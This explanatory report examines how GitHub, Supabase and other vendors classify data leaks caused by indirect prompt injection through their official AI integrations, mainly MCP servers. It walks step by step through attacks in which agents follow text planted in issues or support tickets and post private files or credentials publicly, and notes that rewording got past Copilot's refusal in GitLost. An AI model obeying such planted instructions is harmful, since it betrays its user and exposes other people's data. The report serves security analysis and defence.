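# Product Vulnerability or Expected Agent Behavior: How Vendors Classify Data Leaks Through Their Official AI Integrations

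## How an agent leaks data through an official integration

An official integration is a connector or agent feature that a software vendor publishes so that AI agents can use its service. GitHub, which hosts source code, and Atlassian, whose products handle support tickets and internal documents, both publish one. An agent is a language model that reads data and calls tools in several steps to carry out a task such as working through a backlog of bug reports. Many official integrations use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. An MCP server is a program that offers a service's data and actions through this protocol.

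Since May 2025, security researchers have shown with one vendor's product after another that an outsider can get an agent to leak private data by planting text where the agent will read it. The agent leaks the data through the vendor's own integration, using permissions its user granted, so the outsider doesn't need to steal a password or break into a server. Some vendors have treated this as a bug and fixed it, while others have said the product works as designed.

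### The four parties

A model such as Anthropic's Claude decides whether to answer or call a tool based on the user's request and everything it has read so far. Through training, the model's maker controls how readily it follows instructions that appear in the material it reads rather than in the user's request.

The client is the application that runs the agent and connects it to tools, such as Claude Desktop, Claude Code or Cursor. (The Model Context Protocol's documentation calls this application the "host" and uses "client" for a connector inside it.) The client assembles the text that the model reads. It also controls whether a tool call runs at once or only after the user approves it at a prompt. The protocol's specification says the application must obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but the protocol cannot enforce that rule.

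The integration defines the available tools and executes the calls. Its vendor decides what each tool returns and what checks run. GitHub (2025), for example, added a scan for secrets, meaning credentials such as access keys, in tool calls that involve public repositories. Such a scan can catch a key, but presumably not a salary or a customer's name. The integration also lacks context by design. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the full conversation stays with the application, and a server receives only the information it needs. The server can therefore receive an identical request to open a private file whether the user wanted the file or the agent was following instructions in a stranger's text.

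The user, or an administrator acting for a team, supplies the token, a credential that lets the agent act with the permissions of a user or an application. The user also chooses which services to connect and which tasks to delegate, and can often turn off the approval prompts.

### The leak, step by step

The sequence below follows an attack on GitHub's MCP server that the security company Invariant Labs described in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). The order of the tool calls comes from Ntousakis's *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (2026), a master's thesis at Brown University.

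1. An outsider opens an issue (a bug report or request) in a public repository and writes into it instructions meant for any agent that reads it. The outsider acts here, within GitHub's rules, which let anyone file an issue on a public project.
2. The repository's owner asks an agent to look at the open issues and address them. The user acts, and the request is routine.
3. The agent calls the tool that lists issues. The server returns all of them, including the planted one. The user's token authorizes the call.
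4. The model takes the planted text as part of its task. The agent lists every repository that the token can reach and opens a file in each, including a private one. The agent acts, at the outsider's prompting, and the token authorizes these calls too, because the user has every right to read their own private files.
5. The agent writes what it found into the public repository as a change to a file. Again the agent acts, and again the token authorizes the call, since the owner may write to their own project.
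6. The outsider opens the public page and reads the private data, as any visitor could.

Security practitioners call the movement of text from a private file to a public page exfiltration. Each permission check along the way correctly determined whether the user was allowed to read the file or write to the page, but none covered whether the private text should be made public or who had wanted it there.

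The user could still have stopped the sequence by refusing a tool call. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm individual tool calls by default, but Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The same steps can follow from a support ticket, a sales form or an error report instead of a GitHub issue, provided that the agent can also reach private data and has somewhere to put it.

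### Why the agent follows a stranger's text

The technique is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated it against Bing's chatbot, among other systems. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues also thought future assistants might be open to an attack much like the leaks of 2025, in which an email carries instructions to an assistant that can read personal data and send mail.

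The weakness arises because a model receives the user's request and the stranger's issue as one continuous sequence of text. As Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, a model cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, say, a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which make the database treat the input as data whatever it contains. A language model has no such separation between data and instructions, because it only predicts the next piece of text. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

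Willison, who named prompt injection after SQL injection, stresses that it differs from jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker and tricks a model into saying something embarrassing or forbidden. He complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as a problem for the model's maker. When an agent leaks data through an official integration, the victims are the user and anyone else whose data the token can access.

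### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test for whether a setup can leak data. An agent is at risk when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. In the GitHub sequence, these are the private repository, the public issue and the ability to write to a public page. If any one of the three is missing, the outsider gets no private data, even if the model follows the planted text completely.

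Willison first worried that MCP users would assemble the dangerous combination themselves, with one server for private data and another that reads the web. *GitHub MCP Exploited* then pointed out that GitHub's official server had the whole combination in one package. A few weeks later, Willison found the same in Atlassian's server. His note on *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research* (2025) summarizes an attack in which an outsider files a support ticket, an employee has an agent process it, and the agent posts internal data back to the ticket, where the outsider can read it. Willison doubted that Atlassian had much to fix, but suggested that the server should at least require human confirmation before posting replies an attacker could see.

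Willison notes that when researchers reported earlier leaks in finished products such as ChatGPT and Slack, the vendors almost always fixed them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. Leaks through an official integration are harder to classify. The vendor controls the tools but often not the client or the model, and on a service built for public collaboration, the route out is a feature that customers want. GitHub, for example, could hardly stop users from posting to public repositories.

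The success rate of such attacks has changed. In August 2026 Anthropic published an evaluation it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, which ran 720 injection attempts against three recent Claude models in Claude Code. None succeeded. The models were running in "auto mode", in which software makes most of the approval decisions for the user. People are much worse at making them. Of 1,053 paid testers who each saw one clearly dangerous command among their approval prompts, only 13.6% refused it. Willison, who reports both results in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, accepts that auto mode is better than relying on people to click approve, but he wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. He also describes an attack through a malicious software package that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. The results cover only one vendor's client and models,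 and an MCP server's vendor generally cannot count on its customers using either.

### The confused deputy

Users could get programs to misuse their authority long before language models existed. The standard account is Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Staff had given a compiler permission to write files in its home directory so that it could save statistics about its use. The same directory held the company's billing records. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

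Hardy asks, "Who is to blame?" The answer is not obvious, because the user had only supplied a file name, and the code that wrote the output was correct until someone granted the compiler its extra permission. The compiler, in Hardy's phrase, "serves two masters", and it could not tell the system whose authority it was using to open a given file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. Users could then pass the compiler only files they were already entitled to write.

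An agent with a token is also a deputy of this kind. Hardy's compiler mixed up two sets of permissions, whereas the agent in the GitHub sequence has only the user's permissions and mixes up the people giving it instructions. Capabilities would limit what the agent can access, but would not help it tell whose instructions it is following. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to limit the damage a confused one can do. This advice does not answer Hardy's question about blame. Invariant Labs called the GitHub leak a critical vulnerability affecting the server, but said later in the same post that it was not a flaw in the server's code.

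### What a classification decides

When a researcher reports a leak, the vendor has to decide whether it is a flaw in the product. If the vendor decides it is, it patches the product. The patch reaches every customer at once if the vendor runs the server, but customers who run their own copy must update it. A vendor that sees no flaw may still publish advice on safer settings, which protects the customers who follow it.

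Researchers can earn money through a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reports that meet its published rules. The rules usually depend on a security boundary, a limit on access that the vendor promises its product will enforce, and crossing that boundary counts as a vulnerability. GitHub, for instance, asks researchers in *Raising the bar* (2026) for a working demonstration that an attacker can cross such a boundary. It now rewards reports without significant security impact with branded merchandise, even when they lead to a fix in the code or documentation. A vendor can pay a bounty without telling its customers.

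They learn of a vulnerability through an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw and, typically, the affected versions and the remedy. Software can also act on advisories. According to GitHub's *About Dependabot alerts*, a new entry in the company's advisory database triggers alerts to projects that depend on the vulnerable package. Many advisories carry a CVE, a public identifier for one vulnerability, which scanners and security teams use to track it. The organizations that may assign CVEs are called CNAs, and many are vendors. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a CNA gets the first opportunity to assign a CVE to a vulnerability within its own scope, which often means its own products. A CVE usually comes with a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10, with 9.0 and above counting as critical on current versions of the scale.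 Security teams use the score to decide what to repair first, though *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, warns that it does not measure risk.

A vendor can grant some of these and withhold the rest. The researcher Aonan Guan used planted text to steal credentials through Anthropic, Google and GitHub agents that run in GitHub's automation service, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* (2026). Anthropic raised its severity rating for the report from 9.3 to 9.4, paid $100 and revised a page of its documentation. GitHub first called the finding a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid $500. Google paid an undisclosed sum. None of the three issued an advisory or a CVE, so scanners could not flag the flaws and users on older versions got no warning. In August 2026, however,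 researchers showed that one malicious GitHub issue could let an attacker steal credentials and run code through Claude Code. Anthropic released several patches and assigned a CVE in that case, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*.

Vendors classify leaks through official integrations in four ways. GitHub sees no flaw in its MCP server, because the server can reach only what the user's credentials can reach. Supabase, which hosts databases, treats the leak as a customer configuration problem, because in its view nobody should connect an agent to production data, meaning a business's live records. Others assign the problem to the makers of models and clients, because those are what turn a stranger's text into a tool call. Some vendors have treated the leak as their own bug and fixed it, as Salesforce did in 2025 after researchers planted text in a web sales form and extracted customers'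 details through its Agentforce agent.

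## GitHub's position that the user's token sets the boundary

GitHub considers its MCP server sound as long as it stays within the permissions of the user's token. The company set out this position in 2026, in a blog post and in its bug bounty rules, about a year after the disclosure that raised the question.

### The Invariant disclosure

Invariant Labs published its attack on 26 May 2025. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner set up a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories containing personal projects and details. They ran the attack on Claude 4 Opus in Claude Desktop. The agent opened a pull request (a proposed change) in the Pac-Man project that let anyone read information about the user's private repositories, plan to move to South America and salary.

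Milanta and Beurer-Kellner stress that Claude 4 Opus was very recent and highly aligned, and they conclude that safety training alone will not prevent such leaks. They describe one successful run and give no success rate, so their demonstration shows that the leak was possible with a leading model of the time, but not how often the attack would have worked.

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner call the finding a "critical vulnerability" but also "not a flaw in the GitHub MCP server code itself". These descriptions are compatible if a vulnerability can belong to a combination of parts. They argue that any agent using the server was open to the attack, whatever its model or client, so they had reason to name GitHub's server in the headline. But the attack did not involve tool poisoning, in which someone tampers with a server's tools. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner therefore place the problem in the agent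 system as a whole and say that GitHub alone cannot solve it by patching the server.

DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* came to much the same view, that everything was "working as designed" but the attack was easy to carry out and could do a lot of harm. The server was then still in preview, at version 0.4.0. Somebody had already proposed an optional filter that would show agents only text from people with push access (permission to change the code). DevClass called it crude because it would also hide many useful contributions from outsiders.

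Invariant Labs had a commercial interest in what was blamed for the leak. It recommended continuous scanning of an agent's traffic and a rule limiting the agent to one repository per session, and it sold products for both. That is a reason for some caution about the word "critical" and the claim that the fix has to sit between the agent and the server, where its products worked. It doesn't cast doubt on the leak itself, which the company documented with a full record of the agent's steps.

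### The user's decision to trust

GitHub's 2026 post on shared responsibility is mainly about the bounty program's workload, after a sharp increase in reports that showed no real security impact. One common kind of report describes a user who is harmed by interacting with an attacker's content. GitHub grants that many of these reports are well written and technically accurate, but it rejects them because "the security boundary is the user's decision to trust that content."

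GitHub's argument rests on an analogy with ordinary software development. Git, the version-control program GitHub is built on, can run scripts that come with a repository, so a developer who clones a malicious repository (copies it to their own machine) may run an attacker's code. GitHub regards cloning as an act of trust, so it sees no flaw in Git or in its own service. It hosts over 600 million repositories and acknowledges that some are malicious. It scans for harmful content, but expects users to judge what they interact with, review code before running it and protect their own tokens.

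GitHub puts prompt injection in the same class. In its view, a user who gives an AI tool content containing hidden instructions has chosen to trust that content. GitHub takes the same view when a model produces unexpected output from untrusted input, because the user chose to provide the input.

The security company Tenable's 2025 report about Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, ended similarly. The reply that closed it referred to Workspace Trust, a feature of the code editor VS Code that asks users whether they trust whoever wrote the files in a folder. An agent reading a list of issues normally doesn't ask users whether they trust the people who wrote the issues.

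GitHub has long reasoned this way about conventional apps too. In *Ineligible submissions*, its list of findings that earn no bounty, GitHub tells users that they are responsible for knowing and trusting any app they authorize to act on their account. This precedent fits an agent better than cloning does, because the user picks a client, gives it a token and is therefore responsible for what it does with that token, whether or not they trusted any particular issue.

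### The token as a test

The bounty rules make this boundary testable. According to GitHub's Copilot page, the MCP server uses the user's own credentials, so "it can reach whatever you can reach". GitHub treats a report that an issue influenced the model as prompt injection. To earn a bounty for a flaw in the server, the researcher must show "the server itself returning data your token should not reach", or performing an action the token should not permit. A client calling a tool labeled read-only does not count either, because GitHub regards such labels as advice to the client and does not enforce them as access controls.

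The main strength of this rule is that the server can apply it. The server receives a token with each request and can check whether the token permits that request. It never receives the conversation, so it could not apply a rule about who had prompted the request. The rule also makes disputes easy to settle, because a researcher can send a request with a token that lacks the necessary permission and see whether the private data comes back.

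GitHub has accepted one defect that fails this test. It issued an advisory because a bug in lockdown mode, an optional setting that hides text by authors without push access, mixed up different users' credentials. A server that does this can't guarantee that each request stays within the right person's permissions. That is a security problem even if nobody misleads a model, and the user could not have prevented it with better judgment. In the Invariant attack, by contrast, the server used the right token throughout.

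GitHub probably added the MCP clause between 31 May and 22 November 2026. On 31 May, the Copilot section of *Ineligible submissions* had a general rule on prompt injection but didn't mention the MCP server. By 22 November, the clause was on the bounty program's separate Copilot page, along with new rules for GitHub's coding agent. That page could have had the clause earlier, while the list still lacked it. A second leak, GitLost, became public in July, and it's unclear from these dates whether the clause came before or after it.

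GitHub's general rule on prompt injection is more generous than the clause. GitHub says it already knows that untrusted text can steer Copilot, and it does not pay for reports that show only that. It may pay for reports that demonstrate a concrete impact, such as "cross-repository data exposure", and a private file appearing in a public repository would seem to fit that description.

GitHub sets a different boundary for the Copilot coding agent, a hosted agent that takes on an issue and opens a pull request. This agent works in an environment confined to one repository, and GitHub invites reports that show it reaching any other. The MCP server's boundary is everything the token covers, which may include dozens of repositories.

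The difference is probably that GitHub runs the coding agent's environment and can promise to isolate it, while anyone can connect the MCP server to a client and a model that GitHub has never tested. GitHub has also acted on prompt injection in its other agents. It fixed CamoLeak, a leak through Copilot Chat, and paid a bounty for Comment and Control, the credential theft that Guan demonstrated.

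### GitLost

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which entered public preview on 11 June (GitHub, 2026), falls between the hosted agent and the bare server. A team writes instructions in plain language, and GitHub's software turns them into an automated job that an agent such as Copilot or Claude carries out on GitHub's automation service. GitHub supplies the safeguards, and the customer decides what starts the agent and what it may read.

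In July 2026 the security company Noma showed how to make such an agent leak private data. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes a workflow that started whenever somebody assigned an issue, read the issue's title and text, and replied with a public comment. The workflow could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones. The researchers wrote an issue that looked like a routine request from a vice president of sales. The agent fetched the README, a project's introductory file, from a private repository and posted it in a public comment.

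Copilot refused the simplest version of the planted instruction and complied only after the researchers changed the wording. They used their own repositories, so no outside organization lost data. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* repeats Noma's description of the flaw as critical. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) instead attributes the leak to a workflow with excessive permissions and a guardrail that the researchers could bypass by rewording the instruction.

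GitHub's documentation supports the second description up to a point. According to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, a workflow can read its own repository and public ones by default, but the customer has to add a credential to let it read other private repositories. In its description of the product's security design, GitHub warns that the layer separating a workflow's stages gives no protection if somebody gives a credential or workflow the wrong permissions. Noma's workflow appears to have had the wrong permissions, since it could access the whole organization.

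Noma's research lead, Sasi Levi, sees the agent's access itself as the danger. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi describes the agent as a "credentialed actor" that can read repositories the attacker cannot. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive whom InfoQ quotes, argues that a private repository was never a security boundary and that it kept people out only while every reader of the code was a human employee.

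GitHub's security claims make it harder to dismiss GitLost as a customer's mistake. On 25 November 2026, GitHub's home page for Agentic Workflows advertised six layers of security "that prevent agents from leaking private data". GitHub also named the lethal trifecta there and showed the product cutting off all three parts. This comes close to promising to enforce a security boundary, although GitHub noted that the page shows the default setup and that custom integrations need a separate review.

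GitHub had earlier made a more specific promise. In documentation available in January 2026, it wrote that workflows in public repositories would automatically run in lockdown mode, which was meant to keep the token away from private repositories so that such workflows "cannot inadvertently expose sensitive information". On 17 March, a new version removed automatic lockdown, as GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) records, and replaced it with a filter based on who wrote the text. This filter can keep out a stranger's instructions, but it doesn't stop the agent from reading private data if a planted instruction gets through.

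### How the rules would treat similar leaks

The table applies the November 2026 bounty rules to the two attacks and two variations on them. The outcomes are inferred from the rules and are not decisions by GitHub.

| Leak | Most relevant rule | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant attack, with Claude Desktop as the client | MCP server clause | Ineligible, because the token covered every call |
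| The same attack with Copilot as the client | MCP server clause and general prompt injection rule | Unclear |
| Copilot coding agent reads a private repository outside its assignment | Coding agent rule | Eligible |
| GitLost | Exclusion of open-source projects | No bounty, but GitHub may still fix the product |

A researcher who reported the Invariant attack could cite the exception for cross-repository exposure, but GitHub wrote that rule about Copilot's output, and the attack did not involve Copilot. Arguing that the agent acted without the user's confirmation would probably fail too, because a user who selects "Always Allow" has turned off the approval prompts.

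GitHub's rules conflict when Copilot is the client. The MCP clause refers prompt injection reports back to the general rule, under which cross-repository exposure may qualify. But the clause also sets a narrower condition, that the server must exceed the token's permissions. The text doesn't specify which takes precedence, so a researcher could rely on the general rule and GitHub could answer that the narrower condition applies instead.

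GitLost raises the same conflict, since mcp.directory's *GitLost* identifies the component that leaked the data as an MCP server. That fits the product's documentation, which lists a local copy of GitHub's MCP server as the default way for a workflow to read from GitHub. The report fails under the MCP clause because the token had access to the private README, but it looks eligible under the general rule because the README ended up on a public page.

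The conflict may not affect payment in this case. In its *Security* policy for Agentic Workflows, GitHub excludes its open-source projects from the bounty program and promises to pass findings on to the maintainers. GitHub could therefore agree with Noma entirely, fix the product and still pay nothing. The exclusion is not quite uniform, because the MCP server is also open source but has its own clause in the bounty rules.

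Under these rules, a researcher's chance of a bounty depends heavily on which GitHub product the agent was using and much less on what leaked. All four leaks have the same effect on the owner of the data, because each lets a stranger read a private file.

### Whether GitHub documented GitLost

News reports disagree about whether GitHub changed its documentation. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, Noma had proposed a simple note in the documentation to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories, and GitHub had not added it. GitHub knew that Noma planned to publish but did not respond to questions from The Register. Callahan (2026), in *GitLost*, reports that GitHub issued no CVE, advisory or public statement, but did update its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration. Callahan's article is weak evidence because its publisher, Forkast, presents the author as a "Forkast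 mind", which appears to be its name for an AI writer.

GitHub's documentation shows that neither account is complete. On 31 May 2026, its reference page on the tools that workflows use to read from GitHub had no section on data moving from private to public repositories. GitHub added one within a week of Noma's disclosure, with *feat* (2026), a code change merged on 12 July that lets customers switch off protections against such movement.

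The change covers two protections. Judging by their names and the code comments, one limits a workflow in a public repository to public data, and the other checks whether the agent is writing to a public destination. A customer can turn off both protections or exempt particular servers from the destination check. The product's strict mode rejects turning off both. GitHub also added a warning about this to the new documentation.

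An opt-out makes sense only if the protections are on by default. If they work as the code suggests, they should block a leak like GitLost in a workflow with default settings. But GitHub's description of the change doesn't mention GitLost, and the product's specification had already defined the protections. Noma told GitHub about the flaw before publishing, so its report may have prompted the change, but GitHub could equally have planned it anyway.

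The warning that Noma wanted is still hard to find. As of 22 September, GitHub's guide to working across repositories explained how to add a token for private repositories and how to restrict what the agent can read. It did not mention GitLost or warn that an agent with such a token might post private text in a public comment, although GitHub had documented how to switch off a defense against this kind of leak. The guide gives "all" as the default for the setting that restricts reading, so an agent can use everything its token covers unless the customer narrows that setting.

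### Did the maintainer choose to trust the text?

GitHub's case is weakest in its claim about trust. In the Invariant attack, a maintainer asks an agent to look at the open issues in their own project, where an attacker has left some text. GitHub's post describes victims who "actively seek out and engage with attacker-controlled content", but this maintainer did not seek out anything of the attacker's.

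The maintainer also could not have judged the text beforehand, because people ask for a list of issues to find out what the issues say. Someone who clones a repository can look at its owner, history and code first, but someone who asks about open issues agrees to read whatever has arrived, including text a stranger wrote a minute earlier. Maintainers read strangers' issues every day, and it would be odd to say that by reading them they agree to follow instructions in them.

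Elsewhere, GitHub describes the same text as untrusted. When it introduced secret scanning for the MCP server in August 2025, GitHub warned that public issues and comments can contain instructions that trick agents. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which describes the security design of Agentic Workflows, states that agents "must consume untrusted inputs". Even on the bounty page, GitHub writes that "content the agent reads is untrusted input". These statements are hard to reconcile with a post that treats the user as having decided to trust that content.

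On the most charitable reading, "trust" in the post means accepting a risk. A user who connects an agent to a public project knows, or ought to know, that strangers can write there. GitHub could add that the user chose the client, granted the token and decided whether to keep the approval prompts. This is a fair argument about responsibility, but it depends on users understanding the risk. A user may well know that strangers write issues without realizing that an issue could direct an agent to files in another repository.

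GitHub's argument is stronger for Agentic Workflows. According to GitHub's FAQ, the agent by default sees only text from owners, members and collaborators in public repositories. A team that wants the agent to sort reports from the public has to turn this filter off in the workflow's settings. That is an explicit decision to let strangers' text through, which is much closer to the choice GitHub describes. The accounts of GitLost by InfoQ, SecurityWeek and Expert Insights do not mention whether Noma had turned the filter off, though with it on, an outsider's issue should never have reached the agent.

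Noma's workflow also didn't start until somebody assigned the issue. In the test, this was presumably one of the researchers, since the repositories were theirs. In a real organization, an employee would have chosen to assign the issue to the agent, perhaps after reading what looked like a plausible request from sales. But asking an agent to answer an issue is different from deciding that the answer may include private files.

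The employee might not know that the agent could read them. GitHub lets an administrator store a token under a special name that workflows use automatically, even if their text doesn't mention it. One person can therefore grant the access, another can write the workflow and a third can assign the issue. GitHub's post refers to "the user's decision", but in this case three people each make part of that decision, and none of them may know that the combination lets a stranger's issue reach private code.

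The MCP server can respect a token's limits whether or not anyone trusted the issue, and GitHub can reasonably say that the server did so in the Invariant attack. The token rule determines what the server was allowed to return to the agent, but not whether GitHub should offer an agent private files and a public place to post them in the same session.

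## Supabase's position that the agent should not be connected to production data

Supabase's approach to preventing leaks through its MCP server is to keep private data out of the agent's session. The server lets an agent create tables, run queries and read logs in a customer's database. When researchers showed that an agent using it could leak a customer's secrets, Supabase accepted that the attack was real but blamed the decision to connect the agent to production data, which it now says the server is not meant for.

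### The General Analysis demonstration

By early July 2025 the security company General Analysis had published an attack on a support-ticket system that stored its data in Supabase. Willison (2025) summarizes the attack in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. An attacker files a ticket containing instructions for an agent, and a developer later asks Cursor to list the latest tickets. The agent reads the planted text, opens a private table of integration tokens (credentials for other services) and copies the contents into the ticket's message thread, where the attacker can see them. The agent can open that table because it queries the database as `service_role`, which is exempt from row-level security, the rules that limit which rows a user may read. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, lists the case as an "incident", but Willison and Supabase both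 describe a scenario that General Analysis constructed.

### The engineer's reply in July 2025

An engineer working on Supabase's MCP server replied on Hacker News that, a few weeks earlier, Supabase had begun encouraging read-only mode in its documentation and the server had begun wrapping every query result in a warning. The wrapper puts the result between markers with a random identifier and tells the model not to follow any instructions between them. Supabase had also written automated tests to check that weaker models, such as Anthropic's Haiku 3.5, resisted the attack.

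The engineer said the published attacks stopped working after these changes, but gave no success rates. The engineer called the changes mitigations because any database with private data was still at risk.

Supabase was also planning to let customers choose which Supabase services a token covered and whether it could write to them, and to warn customers before they connected a model to their database. It also wanted to add more guardrails, possibly including a model that detects injections.

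Willison asked in the thread whether a token could be limited to particular tables. The engineer answered that Supabase was experimenting with a second MCP server based on PostgREST, software that gives apps access to a database under its existing permission rules. This server would respect row-level security, but it could not create or alter tables, which a large share of customers had agents do through the main server.

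The engineer also complained that General Analysis "did not follow our responsible disclosure processes" or answer Supabase's messages. General Analysis did not respond to this complaint in the thread, though its co-founder and its chief executive both posted there, so only Supabase's account of the contact is available in the thread. Another participant objected that the only reporting route Supabase listed was HackerOne, a bug bounty platform whose terms they found onerous. Someone else doubted that private disclosure mattered when the remedy was more prompting and documentation. It might have helped a little, since Supabase could have published its warnings before the attack became widely known.

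The two sides disagreed less about the classification than the complaint suggests. The co-founder wrote that the leak was technically "not a responsibility of Supabase MCP" and attributed it to untrusted text in the agent's context, models that cannot separate instructions from data, and a Cursor agent with too much access. The chief executive expected Supabase's fixes to fail, reasoning that effective protection has to sit above the server, where software could label each tool call with the source of the instruction behind it.

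This division of responsibility serves the interests of General Analysis, which says it builds security infrastructure for agents (General Analysis, 2026). It also assigns Supabase too little responsibility for access. The user connects Cursor to the database, but Supabase's server determines which database role runs the queries.

### The September post

Supabase set out its full position in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* on 16 September 2025. It described the risk as "not an MCP-specific vulnerability" and attributed it to the way language models interact with tools. It added that row-level security had remained enforced and that no one had reported a leak of customer data through MCP. It advised customers never to connect an agent directly to production data, and to use a development database, a staging copy (used to test changes before release) or anonymized data instead.

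The first claim is true, but Supabase can still be responsible for preventing a problem that isn't specific to its products. It has to prevent SQL injection in its own code, for example. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SXD0NN2P · supabase/supabase* describes an SQL injection flaw in Supabase's dashboard, which Anthropic found by analyzing the code and had not yet reproduced on a running system. A function put text from a web address into a database query without escaping it (marking it as data). The query ran under a service role, so an attacker could have had much the same access as in the General Analysis attack.

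A programmer can fix that function by escaping the text, but as David C points out, prompt injection has no equivalent fix. Supabase's argument that it cannot fully fix the leak is therefore stronger than its point that other products leak too.

The post also changes Willison's lethal trifecta. It quotes his three conditions correctly, then restates them "in technical terms" as a language model, the ability to call tools, and access to private data. This leaves out exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Read-only mode, which Willison credits Supabase for recommending, would have stopped the demonstrated attack because the agent had to write the stolen tokens into the ticket. Under Supabase's restatement, however, an agent meets all three conditions whether or not it can write.

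Supabase has a reason to worry even about read-only agents. Willison warned on Hacker News that a second tool, such as one that fetches web pages or sends email, can leak the data.

The absence of reported leaks is weak evidence of safety. The server runs a misled agent's query with the developer's authorization, so the theft looks like ordinary work. One participant in the thread suggested that people who give agents full access are the least likely to keep records that would reveal an intrusion. *Systematization of Knowledge* describes the attack as detectable, because no normal support workflow would open the table of integration tokens. That would help a company that monitors a fixed support process, but it would be much less useful for monitoring a developer's agent, which might have good reason to open any table.

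### How row-level security can be "enforced" and protect nothing

A row-level security policy on a table of tickets might let each customer read only their own tickets. A customer with two tickets who queries the whole table gets two rows. The same query returns every row when `service_role` sends it, because that role is exempt from the policy.

The database's rules allow the agent to read everything while still blocking a customer who tries to see someone else's ticket through the app. In that sense, Supabase is right that the protections stayed in force. But they did not limit this agent, as Supabase concedes when it adds that the server may operate at a higher privilege, "as was this case". The post later warns that an agent may expose data "even though RLS is still applied", which is misleading if the agent uses a role exempt from RLS.

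Running the agent under an ordinary role would help only if that role had fewer rights than the developer. Otherwise the policies would allow the agent's queries, just as the user's token allowed the agent's calls in the GitHub attack.

One participant in the Hacker News thread proposed a stricter rule, under which an agent would have no more rights than the least trusted person whose text it had read. An agent handling a stranger's ticket could then open only what the stranger could open. The participant expected this to be very hard to get right, because the agent's permissions might have to shrink with each new piece of text. With the PostgREST server, a team can apply a cruder version by giving the agent a role that reads tickets and has no access to the tokens, provided the role is set up correctly.

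### The case for a development tool

The best defense of Supabase's view came from the Hacker News commenter tptacek, who compared its server to a database command line, a program that runs whatever query its user types. Experimenting with such a program on a production database would be reckless, but developers use one every day with test data. Nobody reports the program's ability to read or delete a table as a vulnerability, because running such queries is its purpose.

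An agent that helps build an app has to create tables, change them and look at the results. A database role narrow enough to be safe around customers' records would probably be too narrow for this work. If the database holds only invented records, the same planted ticket could still mislead the agent, but the attacker would get made-up names and dummy credentials.

The server also lacks the context to identify dangerous text. Another participant asked what it should do for a customer who stores example prompt injections to train a detector, or whose rows are supposed to contain instructions. The server cannot distinguish these customers from any others because it has no access to the conversation.

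Narrower tools don't solve the problem by themselves. In the same thread, Willison imagined an agent with only three approved operations: fetch private sales figures, fetch unanswered support tickets, and attach an answer to a ticket. Each is reasonable alone, but together they let someone submit a ticket that makes the agent attach the sales figures as the answer, even though the agent never writes its own query.

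Keeping the agent away from support tickets would not be enough, because customers' text appears throughout a production database. One commenter gave the example of the second line of a delivery address. An agent answering a developer's routine question about orders could read instructions planted there. Supabase's rule is blunt, but it covers all these cases because it denies the agent access to both the private data and the text written by strangers.

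### Customers who build on production

Supabase's argument from intended use works only if customers know what that use is, and in July 2025 they could easily have missed it. Willison wrote in the thread that Supabase's MCP documentation did not tell people to keep the server away from production, and that he wished it did. Supabase already recommended read-only mode, but its stated reason was to prevent an agent from making unintended changes. A developer who trusted the agent not to break anything could have read that advice without realizing that data might leak. By September, Supabase had a security guide whose first recommendation was to use non-production data. Supabase seems to have stated this limit clearly only after General Analysis published the attack.

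Customers also need a separate database to connect the agent to. Supabase admits in the September post that many don't have one, writing that "vibe coders", people who build software largely by asking an AI to write it, "are developing on production databases". The post's author at first wanted to dispute the researchers' setup, then accepted it as "the new reality". The author adds that a security team would never approve such a setup, but these customers have no security team. Supabase's slogan, which appears below the post, is "Build in a weekend, scale to millions", and a customer who follows it might well keep developing on the same database after the product has users.

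The advice to use separate data is still sound. But Supabase says that some of its customers connect the agent to production data, so it cannot treat this as an unforeseeable mistake. In the same passage, it accepts part of the responsibility by writing that it is "up to us" to help these customers deploy as securely as possible, though it does not call the server defective.

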